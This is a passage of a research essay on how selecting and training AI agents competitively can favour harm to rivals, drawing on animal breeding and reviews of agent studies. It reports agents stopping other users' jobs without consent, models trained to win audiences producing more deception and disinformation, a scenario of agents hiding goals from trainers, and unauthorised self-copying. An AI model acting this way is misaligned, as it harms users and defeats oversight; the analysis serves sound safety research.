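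The prompts caused this conflict by giving the agents incompatible goals, and no score rewarded an agent for beating the others. Sharing the same weights didn't protect the agents from each other, because their goals still conflicted and nobody was selecting among them.

Agents can also do a lot of damage without attacking anyone. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They checked for openings so often that one run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

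### One agent for each user

Most users don't ask their agents to defeat anybody, but the agents may still need the same resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

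The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when team members could communicate. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often both the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
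|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Much of the gap came from poor coordination. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later date or some alternative instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate to 95.3%, above the single agent's.

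Some agents did harm others' work. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another language model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human judgements.

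Episodes with such takeovers usually had higher total scores than episodes of the same scenario without them, perhaps because the agents were stopping unimportant jobs to make room for valuable ones. Opus 5's restraint protected individual users but may have left less useful work using the budget. A developer who selected teams by total output might therefore favour the agents that interfered.

In the group orders and bookings, at least one agent in 65% to 77% of team episodes changed something against another user's stated request, for example by removing a dish that user had asked for. Agents often committed the order before they had seen the request, so these changes don't necessarily show disregard for the other users. Someone had sent the request to the committing agent in at least 94% of completed episodes, but that agent had it in view in only 47% to 67%.

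Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns, compared with 45.5% without the rule. For Sonnet 5 teams, the rate rose from 30.3% to 62.3%.

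## Would agents selected this way keep harming others after training?

An agent that harms its rivals in training may have learned a tactic for that contest, or a disposition to harm that it takes elsewhere. Suppose we took one of the apple-gathering agents that fired at each other more often where apples were scarce, and moved it to a field with plenty of apples. The shooting was a tactic if the agent stopped, and a disposition if it kept firing when the shots no longer won it anything.

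An agent can have such a disposition without wanting to hurt anyone. If every field in training is short of apples, an agent that fires at whoever comes near can do as well as one that checks the supply first, so it may never learn to check. But behaviour doesn't always carry over. For example, family selection made Muir's hens safer in shared cages but didn't make the males gentler.

### Four routes to a spiteful preference

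Macé and colleagues focus on spiteful preferences because they expect an agent to protect what it wants, so a wish to harm others should outlast most habits. They describe four ways training could favour such a wish.

A spiteful preference could work as a commitment device. Suppose two agents must divide 10 units. One makes a single offer, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. An agent that cares only about its own share will accept 1 unit, so a partner who knows this offers 1. Now suppose the agent also counts each unit its partner gets as a loss of half a unit. An offer of 3 leaves the partner with 7 and is worth 3 − 3.5, or −0.5, so the agent refuses. An offer of 4 is worth 4 − 3, or 1, so it accepts. A partner who knows this offers 4, and the spiteful agent gets four times as much as the ordinary one.

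The agent's spite is a real preference and not a bluff, because it would rather get nothing than 3 units. Selection favours that preference because it brings better offers, which is why one reader of the post questioned whether it is really spite. Economists call such models indirect evolutionary game theory. Players pursue whatever they prefer, and selection acts on those preferences according to the payoffs they bring.

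This route works only if others can see the preference. A partner who mistakes the spiteful agent for an ordinary one offers 1 unit, which the agent refuses, so it gets nothing. Macé and colleagues note that in these models, selection doesn't favour preferences about other agents' outcomes when nobody can observe those preferences.

The second route is that training may instil a wish for rivals to do badly instead of a wish to do the task well. When a developer copies only the top scorer, wanting rivals to do badly is a direct proxy for a high relative score. This route doesn't depend on what others believe.

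An agent could also learn spite by imitating people. People often retaliate when they gain nothing from it, for example against partners in economic games whom they know they won't meet again. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. A model trained on such behaviour could learn spite without ever competing with another agent, so changing how developers select top performers wouldn't prevent this.

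The last route is faulty generalisation, in which an agent learns the wrong lesson from training that rewarded spite only slightly or not at all. Macé and colleagues suggest this may explain why human vengeance, which could have evolved as a deterrent, is sometimes disproportionate. They also describe agents that cooperate because each would respond to a single betrayal by never cooperating again. If no agent betrays another during training, the punishment is never used, so training doesn't make it milder. The first partner to make a mistake after training would then lose the agent's cooperation permanently.

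One reader of the post pointed out that spitefulness in people correlates strongly with psychopathy (0.74) and sadism (0.59), so training that reduced one of these traits in an AI might reduce the others. Another said that human evolution is a good guide only if AI training includes a phase in which agents compete, which language model training at the time did not.

### Whether early motives last

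Developers usually train an agent in stages, so a preference formed in an early contest might not last until training ends. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities.

In the first, which they call high path-dependence, an agent starts with rough motives that happen to earn reward, such as getting other agents out of the way. These motives eventually become a fixed goal. By then the agent understands that it is in training, and it behaves well so that it can pursue its goal later. Further training changes the goal very little because the agent is already earning high rewards.

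In the second case, low path-dependence, the finished agent depends only on what the training objective rewards and which kinds of solutions neural networks tend to learn.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on contests and then, for much longer, on shared tasks in which harming others earns nothing. If training is highly path-dependent, the agent might keep a wish to harm that it formed in the contests and hide it during the shared tasks. If path-dependence is low, the agent should end up much like one that had never competed.

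Low path-dependence doesn't necessarily make agents safe, though. If the final objective still includes contests in which only the highest scorer is kept, an agent could become spiteful because it adopted that objective.

Macé and colleagues aren't confident that developers can make a misaligned AI less spiteful. If training is highly path-dependent, developers would have to predict which motives a contest produces and what goal those motives turn into. If it is not, developers would need networks that don't tend to settle on deceiving their trainers, and a goal that carries over to new situations as intended. Macé and colleagues would lose interest in the project if, for example, networks did not form motives about other agents' preferences even after long training in mixed-motive games.

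Removing spite might also make an agent easier to exploit. In the bargaining example, the agent would again receive offers of 1 unit. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may not be able to tell how spiteful an AI is. But if they can't tell, spite also works poorly as a commitment, and there is less reason to expect it to evolve for that purpose.

### Competition or domestication

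Researchers also disagree about whether competition between AI developers will favour selfish systems. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that it will in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects AI systems to meet the three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread. He also expects companies under pressure to adopt whichever agents work best. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so agents with weaker constraints would tend to spread.

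Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. This broad definition often covers an AI that automates a task and leaves someone unemployed, which isn't sabotage of a competitor. The victims he has in mind are mainly people, not rival agents.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding also meets the three conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders have often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people, and AI developers can likewise discard systems that show signs of selfishness. They add that competition can reward safety, as it did when airlines competed for passengers who wanted safe flights and flying became much safer.

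Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's argument. They would expect selfish agents to evolve if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for resources. They also say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army could breed lethal systems on purpose, and potato breeders have accidentally produced poisonous varieties.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't, but they are more worried about both. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeding AI can go wrong even under human control, because people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite AI systems that have already copied themselves without authorisation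 by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have nearly always worked from outward traits, without understanding the genetics. That is true, but it doesn't remove the risk. He also argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that greater intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. People have spent decades selecting stronger chess programs, and the programs are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is weak evidence about agents that can run commands on other people's computers.

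The commercial hens in Muir's comparison were fully domesticated, yet most of those in shared cages died. Their breeder had never scored them on how they affected one another. Human control over reproduction therefore doesn't prevent harm that the breeder fails to measure.

This doesn't refute Boudry and Friederich's main claim, which is about AI systems that seek dominance over people, because the hens were a danger to other hens and not to the company. The hens don't support Hendrycks very well either, since attacking others couldn't have helped them breed while they lived in single cages. Harm to group mates seems to depend more on what the breeder measures than on whether there is a breeder. Muir's own line was just as domesticated, but he selected for survival in shared cages, and far fewer of his hens died.

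An experiment with language models found the same kind of side effect. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, it also paid 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) that it wrote. The average agent wrote 309 tokens in the first round, a rate that would bankrupt it in the fifth. New agents with rewritten copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced the bankrupt ones.

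By the last round, average length had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". The market didn't reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also made more mistakes (the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82). In a second market, which fined agents for wrong answers instead, accuracy rose to 94%. Without any selection, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, not a significant change, so the rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy in the first market.

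People set the rules in both markets, so these agents were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. The second market supports the philosophers' view that selectors can get what they select for, and the first shows how an unmeasured trait can get worse. The low accuracy would have hurt customers but not competitors, since the agents had no way to affect one another.

The agents didn't know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they couldn't have been scheming. Selection acted on the population, so inspecting any single agent's motives would have missed it. The paper links this to Hammond and colleagues' 2025 question of whether aligning each model is enough or whether developers also need to manage how groups of agents behave.

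### Deception that wins an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to testing whether competitive training changes how a model behaves. Two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote two sales pitches for the same product, two campaign messages for the same candidate, or two social media posts about the same news story. Twenty simulated readers then voted for the one they preferred. Training reinforced the winner and discarded the loser. In one version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

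That version won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, depending on the task. The table shows how often another language model, GPT-4o, flagged the messages before and after this training.

| Flagged behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
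| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model's output described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. Like the simulated readers, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases.

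Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou report that Qwen's social media disinformation rose 188.6%, which is about three extra posts in every hundred. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose by 18% to 19% on average. Campaign disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

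The trained models were compared with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the change came from rewarding winners and how much from further training on the models' own writing. The control matters because accuracy in the market experiment's neutral group drifted upward by 29 percentage points without any selection.

El and Zou tested the models on products, candidates and news stories that weren't in the training data, so the deception carried over to new cases. But the task and the type of audience stayed the same. A model that exaggerates in every sales pitch may still be honest when someone asks it to check a contract.

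El and Zou cite evidence that bad habits can spread further than this. Betley and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of unsafe examples, such as insecure computer code, and found harmful or deceptive behaviour in unrelated areas. Their training examples were unsafe, whereas most of the winning sales pitches were honest, so a contest might have to reward deception much more often to have the same effect.

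None of these experiments measures harm to rivals. The trained models attacked opponents in their campaign messages, for instance by accusing the "radical progressive left" of assaulting the Constitution. But both messages in a contest were always for the same candidate, so the attacks weren't aimed at the rival message.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes a bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents competed more directly. Agents that rewrote their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. The losing bidders presumably missed out on work, but the deception was aimed at the client, and the agents changed through these rewrites rather than through selection.

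A researcher could test for a lasting disposition by training two copies of a model on the same game, rewarding one for beating its opponent and the other for its own points. Each copy would then work beside an unfamiliar agent on a new task where it would lose a point and gain nothing by interfering with that agent. If the copy trained to win interfered more often, competitive training would have left it with a tendency to harm others outside the original game.

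## Does selecting whole groups remove the harm?

If the breeder keeps or rejects whole cages, a hen gains nothing by pecking her cage mates, because the eggs they fail to lay count against her too. But group selection is a less complete remedy for harm within groups than Muir's hens suggest, because some harmful traits also raise a group's score.

### Why the average doesn't fall

A candidate's total breeding value, T = D + (n − 1) × S, is its heritable contribution to its group's combined score. A breeder who ranks groups by average score therefore ranks them by their members' combined T, plus chance.

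Keeping the best groups changes the next generation's average by

intensity × [1 + (n − 1) × r] × V(T) / (n × SD(group average)).

This formula is rearranged from the one in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. The 1 stands for the candidate's own T, and (n − 1) × r for its resemblance to its group mates. Under individual selection, a sufficiently negative covariance between direct and social effects could make the average fall. In this formula, that covariance appears only inside V(T), which can't be negative because it is a variance. The expected change is therefore zero or positive, as long as group mates are at least as alike as strangers.

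Harm can still grow while the average rises. A quail with a D of +6 grams and an S of −0.1 grams takes a little from each of its 15 cage mates, but its T is +4.5 grams, so group selection favours it. In general, the social effect under group selection moves in proportion to

Cov(D, S) + (n − 1) × V(S).

For the quail in Muir's experiment this is −1.2 + 15.6, or +14.4, so harm shrinks. For pairs of animals with a V(D) of 1, a V(S) of 0.2 and a correlation of −0.6, the covariance is −0.27, and adding V(S) gives −0.07. A breeder who kept the best pairs would raise the average but make the animals slightly worse partners. Group selection removes harm when the rest of the group loses more than the harmer gains, and it can spread harm when the group loses less.

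### A partial weight on the group

Breeders don't have to choose between the bird and the cage. Under multilevel selection, each bird's index is its own score plus g times the sum of its group mates' scores. The covariance between this index and T is

[g + r + (n − 2) × g × r] × V(T) + (1 − g) × (1 − r) × [V(D) + (n − 1) × Cov(D, S)].

Setting g to 0 gives the earlier formula for individual selection. Setting g to 1 removes the second half, which is the only part that can be negative.

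The table applies this to the quail estimates from Muir and colleagues. It gives the expected gain in grams per generation when the chosen parents' index is one standard deviation above average.

| Cage mates | Own weight only (g = 0) | g = 0.2 | Whole cage (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Half siblings | 4.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Full siblings | 7.2 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

A group weight (g) of 0.2 captures about 95% of the gain from full group selection when cage mates are half siblings and about 83% when they are strangers. Muir and colleagues write in their abstract that a weight of 0.2 is nearly optimal whoever shares the cage, but in their discussion they say that groups of strangers require a weight of about 0.8 to come close to the full gain.

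At g = 0.2, each cage mate counts a fifth as much as the bird itself, but the 15 of them together count three times as much. In a cage of four, the three cage mates would together count only 0.6 times as much as the bird. A developer who used the same g for small teams would therefore be applying much weaker group selection.

### Group selection or kin selection?

Biologists have argued for decades about how to describe results like these. In the kin selection account, an individual's genes spread according to their effects on the individual and its relatives, with each relative weighted by relatedness. In the classical group selection account, whole groups reproduce or die out. Muir and colleagues note that many biologists think group selection rarely matters in nature, because it works best in small groups of close relatives that seldom exchange members with other groups. Some critics say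 it can succeed only where selection within groups is negligible.

In simple cases the two accounts give the same answer, and the proof is short. Tiokhin and colleagues use an equation by George Price that splits the change in a trait into two parts:

change = V(between groups) × slope between groups + V(within groups) × slope within groups.

(The left side also includes average fitness, which doesn't affect the direction of change.) Each slope measures how much fitness rises with the trait. Suppose each unit of a harmful trait gives its carrier *a* extra offspring, and each unit in the group's average costs every member *h* offspring. Within a group everyone suffers the same loss, so the slope is *a*. Between groups, the slope is *a* − *h*. Adding the two parts gives

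change = *a* × V(total) − *h* × V(between groups).

The trait therefore spreads if *a* is greater than *h* times the share of variation that lies between groups. That share is *r*, the average relatedness of a member to its group, counting itself, so the condition is *a* > *rh*. This is Hamilton's rule for a behaviour that benefits the actor and harms the recipients. If *a* is 1 and *h* is 4, the trait spreads when *r* is below a quarter, whichever account we use.

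Lehmann, Keller and colleagues put this view in the title of a 2007 paper, *Group Selection and Kin Selection: Two Concepts but One Process*. The algebra is this simple only when effects are additive. It also doesn't settle which description better explains the causes, and much of the remaining debate is about that question.

The formula for the multilevel index has a similar symmetry, since swapping g and r leaves the covariance unchanged. For the quail, the covariance is 60.6 whether the breeder houses half siblings together and looks only at each bird's own weight, or houses strangers together and gives cage mates a weight of 0.25. But the expected gain is 4.2 grams in the first case and 2.1 grams in the second, because the second index includes the chance variation in 15 other birds' weights. Changing the housing and changing the scoring therefore have different results for a breeder,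 even if one theory covers both.

Muir's hen programme changed relatedness and group scoring at the same time, so its results can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Separating them would take four lines of hens, with sisters and strangers each under individual and group selection, as in the robot experiments. The quail experiment has a milder version of the problem. In the statistical model, the effective g was about 0.23 for birds in the kin cages and 0 for those in the random cages. On the estimates in the table, housing half siblings together would by itself raise the gain from 0.5 to 4.2 grams, and the weight on cage mates would account for most of the remaining gain.

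### Agents that share a reward network

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, ran the closest test on learning agents. They trained a population of 50 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or Harvest for 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear away waste, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and a bare patch never recovers. In both games an agent could tag another; the tagger lost 1 point and the target lost 50.

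The agents learned by trial and error, and population-based training copied the ones with the highest scores. Some agents also had a tiny reward network that converted the rewards of all five players into an extra internal reward, so the other players' success could raise or lower an agent's internal reward. Selection shaped the reward networks in one of two ways. In the individual version, each agent had its own reward network, which spread if that agent scored well. In the shared version, the program drew one reward network from a separate population, gave it to all five players and selected it on their total score. The policy networks, which chose the agents' actions, still competed on individual scores.

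Wang and colleagues also tried grouping agents by how cooperative they had recently been.

| Reward network | Grouping | Cleanup score | Harvest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Near zero | About 400 |
| Individual | Random | Near zero | Moderately better |
| None | By cooperativeness | Near zero | About 400 |
| Individual | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Very high | Very high |

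Five agents score 400 in Harvest when they strip the field as fast as they can. The shared networks did as well as a reward researchers designed by hand to make agents dislike inequality. The networks are also more practical because they didn't need the program to identify cooperative agents in advance.

In Harvest, agents with individual reward networks tagged one another more than agents with shared ones, so individual selection was associated with more attacks. Tagging was also more common when the networks used the rewards players expected instead of those they had recently received, so the networks' inputs mattered as well as how Wang and colleagues selected them. Agents tagged each other much less overall in Cleanup, and the near-zero scores there came mainly from agents failing to help with cleaning, not from sabotage.

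The best shared networks in Cleanup seem to have made agents enjoy seeing others rewarded. This preference is roughly the opposite of the spiteful ones that worry Macé and colleagues, and it suggests that selecting on a group's score can shape what agents find rewarding. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the preference lasted in other games.

The experiment has the same ambiguity as Muir's family cages, because the success of the shared version may owe as much to relatedness as to the group score. All five players had the same reward network, so they were clones in that respect. Because the program assigned policies at random, any one player's score would have averaged a fifth of the group's total. Selecting the shared network on one randomly chosen player's score should therefore have favoured the same networks, though with more noise.

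Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their setup isn't a typical case of multilevel selection, because the policy networks constantly switched between reward networks. The setup also let every agent see every other agent's exact rewards, which is seldom possible in real systems.

### Teams of language models

Language models show the underlying problem too. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), models played a game in which a group must contribute enough to reach a target or risk a loss. When selection compared models only with others in their group, it favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. At one high level of risk, groups of models selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In populations of seven or eight agents, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead at moderate and high risk, which fits the theory of small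 populations.

Several recent systems select or redesign whole teams, although their developers mostly wanted better answers and weren't studying harm. *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a complete team as the candidate, described by each agent's model, instructions and tools, and by which agents can pass work to which. A language model changes one kind of component at a time, or combines two teams by taking the communication links from one and agents' features from both. Another language model scores the results, and the system subtracts a penalty for computing cost and time. The best team for each task joins a pool from which later searches start.

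On a reasoning benchmark, EvoMAS scored 58.7%, compared with 48.2% for a method that evolves agents individually. Part of the gap came from letting the search choose a different model for each role. With one model for every role, EvoMAS reached at most 52.8%. Hu and colleagues started from cooperative designs and didn't consider agents with conflicting goals, so the higher score doesn't show whether selecting whole teams prevents sabotage within them.

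*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) applies a similar search to teamwork strategies, while the members' underlying models stay the same. One member reads transcripts of the team's earlier attempts and proposes new roles, stages or rules for combining answers, and the full team tries each proposal.

The names of these systems can mislead. The program in *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents one by one, although the paper calls the group the unit of evolution. Each agent's rank depends on its own success at coding tasks multiplied by the square root of a measure of novelty. The top two become parents and share their experience with each other's offspring. This method solved 71.0% of tasks on a software benchmark, compared with 56.7% for a method without sharing. But because it selects individuals and only then has them cooperate,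 it would offer no protection if agents could hurt each other's scores.

In *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a supervising agent watches one team, works out why it is stuck and redesigns it, rather than selecting among teams. On one task it went through more than 100 designs. A supervisor like this could notice one member obstructing another and change the rules, but it isn't guaranteed to. Group selection penalises obstruction that lowers a team's performance even if nobody notices it.

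### Slower selection and noisier credit

A developer with 1,000 agents in teams of ten has only 100 team scores to compare. As with the robots, this slows improvement when teammates are unrelated and don't affect one another. In groups of 16, agents would improve a quarter as fast as under individual selection.

Larger groups are even harder to tell apart, because the average scores of groups of 64 such agents vary only a quarter as much as those of groups of four. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* used both sizes. The experimenters had each agent play only four games, since more games would have averaged out the lucky groupings that multilevel selection acts on.

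Whether the slowdown is worth accepting depends on the task. Ladley, Wilkinson and Young (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Business*, simulated 64 players in eight groups. Every pair within a group played 200 rounds of a two-choice game, and the program kept either the best half of the players or the best half of the groups. Ladley and colleagues repeated this for 14,641 sets of payoffs. Group selection gave higher average scores in many games where individual and group interests conflicted, including the prisoner's dilemma. It also produced the highest-scoring individuals in nearly half of all games, because players score well in cooperative groups.

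Individual selection did better in a small region where the ideal group was half cooperators and half defectors. The rarer type earned more there, so individual selection corrected any imbalance.

The comparison somewhat favours group selection because the program copied winning groups intact, so players kept partners they did well with. Under individual selection, it reshuffled everyone each generation. Some of group selection's advantage could have come from keeping groups together.

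Team scores also make it hard to tell which agent deserves the credit. In *EVOCHAMBER* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three agents work on each task, and the result updates the skill estimate of all three by the same rule. A weak agent that works with two strong ones will look better than it is. The system retires agents whose recent scores stay below average, but those scores partly depend on their teammates.

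*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes comparing the team's result with an estimate of what it would have been without a given agent. An agent that hindered its partner would lose credit, because the partner would have done better alone. This resembles estimating the total breeding value directly. The method often improved the performance of agent pairs on mathematics problems, though the gains varied between models and datasets.

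A simple team score is sometimes good enough. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective reward without dividing the credit. It cites earlier work on StarCraft tasks in which agents that shared parameters and learned from the team's reward alone matched methods with more elaborate credit schemes. Those agents learned over many attempts, so the results are weaker evidence that a team score is enough when selecting among a few dozen teams.

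### Free riders and lost variety

An agent that leaves the work to its teammates gets the same team score as they do. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents" as a persistent problem when agents train together. Group selection does work against them, because a team with an idle member tends to do worse, but it works slowly if one idle member makes little difference. Learning can even encourage idleness. Suppose making an effort lowers an agent's own score by 1 point and adds 5 points to a total that ten agents share equally. The agent gets back only half a point, so it learns not to make the effort, although the team loses a net 4 points each time it doesn't.

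A developer who removes low scorers may remove useful members. In one of Ladley and colleagues' games, a pair earned 11 points when one player took 10 and the other 1, but only 8 when both cooperated. The player who earned 1 scored poorly but made the group's best result possible. Individual selection eliminated such players, and average scores fell.

Selecting groups can also reduce variety when the groups are families, because keeping the best groups means keeping only a few families. This increases inbreeding and limits later progress. Muir kept quail in 24 cages of 16 birds. A breeder who kept the best fifth of the kin cages would draw every parent from about five fathers' families, while one who chose individual birds could draw parents from all 24. Inbreeding is the main reason Muir and colleagues prefer to give the group only partial weight. *The prospects of selection for social genetic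 effects to improve welfare* recommends combining group selection with a method that limits inbreeding.

A population of near-identical software agents gives selection few differences to act on, though the agents don't suffer from inbreeding as animals do. Zhang and colleagues found that always picking the three agents with the highest skill estimates makes this problem worse, because those agents then get all the experience. They therefore pick one agent for skill, another partly for how well it complements the first, and a third largely because it has had little practice.

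### Harm outside the group

Wade's beetle experiments showed that group selection can't protect anyone whose losses don't lower the group's score. With AI teams, the people who lose out may be customers or patients.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a team can let outsiders down without any member meaning harm. The study concerns teamwork rather than selection, since the researchers did not breed new agents from the better teams. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. Each had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked that the program catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

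With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to one another. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they found that it endangered patients. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but only 4 points more after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This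 is an association, and it was weaker in the news task. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

If a developer had selected these teams by how much money their programs saved, the more dangerous programs would have tended to win, because treating fewer patients costs less. The patients' deaths would affect selection only if the developer included them in the team's score.

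Agents selected as a group may still harm rival groups. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas within and between competing groups. Combining group competition with repeated encounters made some models more cooperative, but mainly towards members of their own group. Tiokhin and colleagues warn that larger cooperative groups can also harm their competitors more effectively.

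The theory of sabotage applies to teams as well as individuals. The earlier attack, which takes 1 point from the attacker and 10 from a random rival, is worthwhile only when there are fewer than 11 competitors, so it doesn't help an agent competing against 99 others. If a developer puts those 100 agents into ten teams and selects among the teams, there are only ten competitors, and a team benefits from attacking another. Scoring all ten teams on their joint total would remove the incentive, but the developer would then have one score for all 100 agents and nothing to compare it with.

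## What else can a training designer change?

Selecting whole teams is one way to stop rewarding agents for harming their competitors. A designer can also keep candidates apart, score them differently, choose whom they meet, or penalize each one for the harm it does to the others.

### Keeping candidates apart

If each AI agent has its own copy of the task, its own files and enough hardware that others don't slow it down, agents can't harm each other in any way during selection. This separation has few drawbacks for jobs that an agent does alone, such as translation.

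The drawback, as with Muir's commercial hens, is that the scores then don't measure how a candidate treats others. Pig breeders face the same problem. Brajon, Ahloy-Dallaire and colleagues (2020) warn in *The Role of Genetic Selection on Agonistic Behavior and Welfare* that judging sows housed alone can bias estimates of their breeding potential and eventually reduce productivity.

Breeders can recover some of the missing information from relatives housed in groups, as in the commercial hen programme described earlier. In *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) predict that this would add 18 days of survival per generation in crossbred hens if each candidate had one cage of full siblings, and 35 days if it had ten. They predict a gain of 24 days from selecting whole cages of full siblings. This is easier for AI developers because they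 can copy a model exactly. They can train each model alone, put several copies of it in a shared environment, and select on how the copies do together.

### Scoring on absolute performance

A developer could keep every agent that gathers more than 100 units of food, however many agents that is. Agents would then not be compared with each other, so harming a rival purely to outrank it would no longer help an agent get selected.

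With a fixed threshold, an agent can still benefit from harming others if the harm wins it resources. For example, an agent that would otherwise fall short with 95 units can reach the threshold by taking 10 from a neighbour. Similarly, a fixed minimum weight wouldn't have stopped Muir's quail from gaining by crowding out their cage mates.

A fixed bar also stops working as the population improves, because eventually nearly everyone passes. If the developer raises the bar to follow the population's average, the score becomes relative again, because an agent can lower the bar by harming its rivals. Raising the bar on a schedule set in advance avoids this.

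In games, the result always depends on the opponent. *A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a common solution, testing every candidate against the same opponents. Some can come from a "Hall of Fame" of winners from earlier generations. Beating a past winner doesn't lower a current rival's score, as with the old champions in Core War.

### Grouping copies

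If a developer surrounds each agent with copies of itself and compares groups copied from different networks, a harmful trait lowers the scores of the group that has it, as with the pecking clones. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a network that always cooperates earns 3 points against itself and one that always defects earns 1, so the developer keeps the cooperator.

Training a single network against itself usually works differently. In the standard method, each player learns from its own reward and treats the other's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. Against a cooperating copy, defecting earns 4 instead of 3, so training reinforces defection. The copy also learns to defect, and both end up earning 1.

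Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves led to greedy play in all three of the two-player games they tested. In one game, Trust-and-Split, players exchange messages about how much they value some coins and then propose how many to take. Over many rounds, both players do best if whoever values the coins more takes them all. The trained agents truthfully said how much they valued the coins, but then each asked for all of them.

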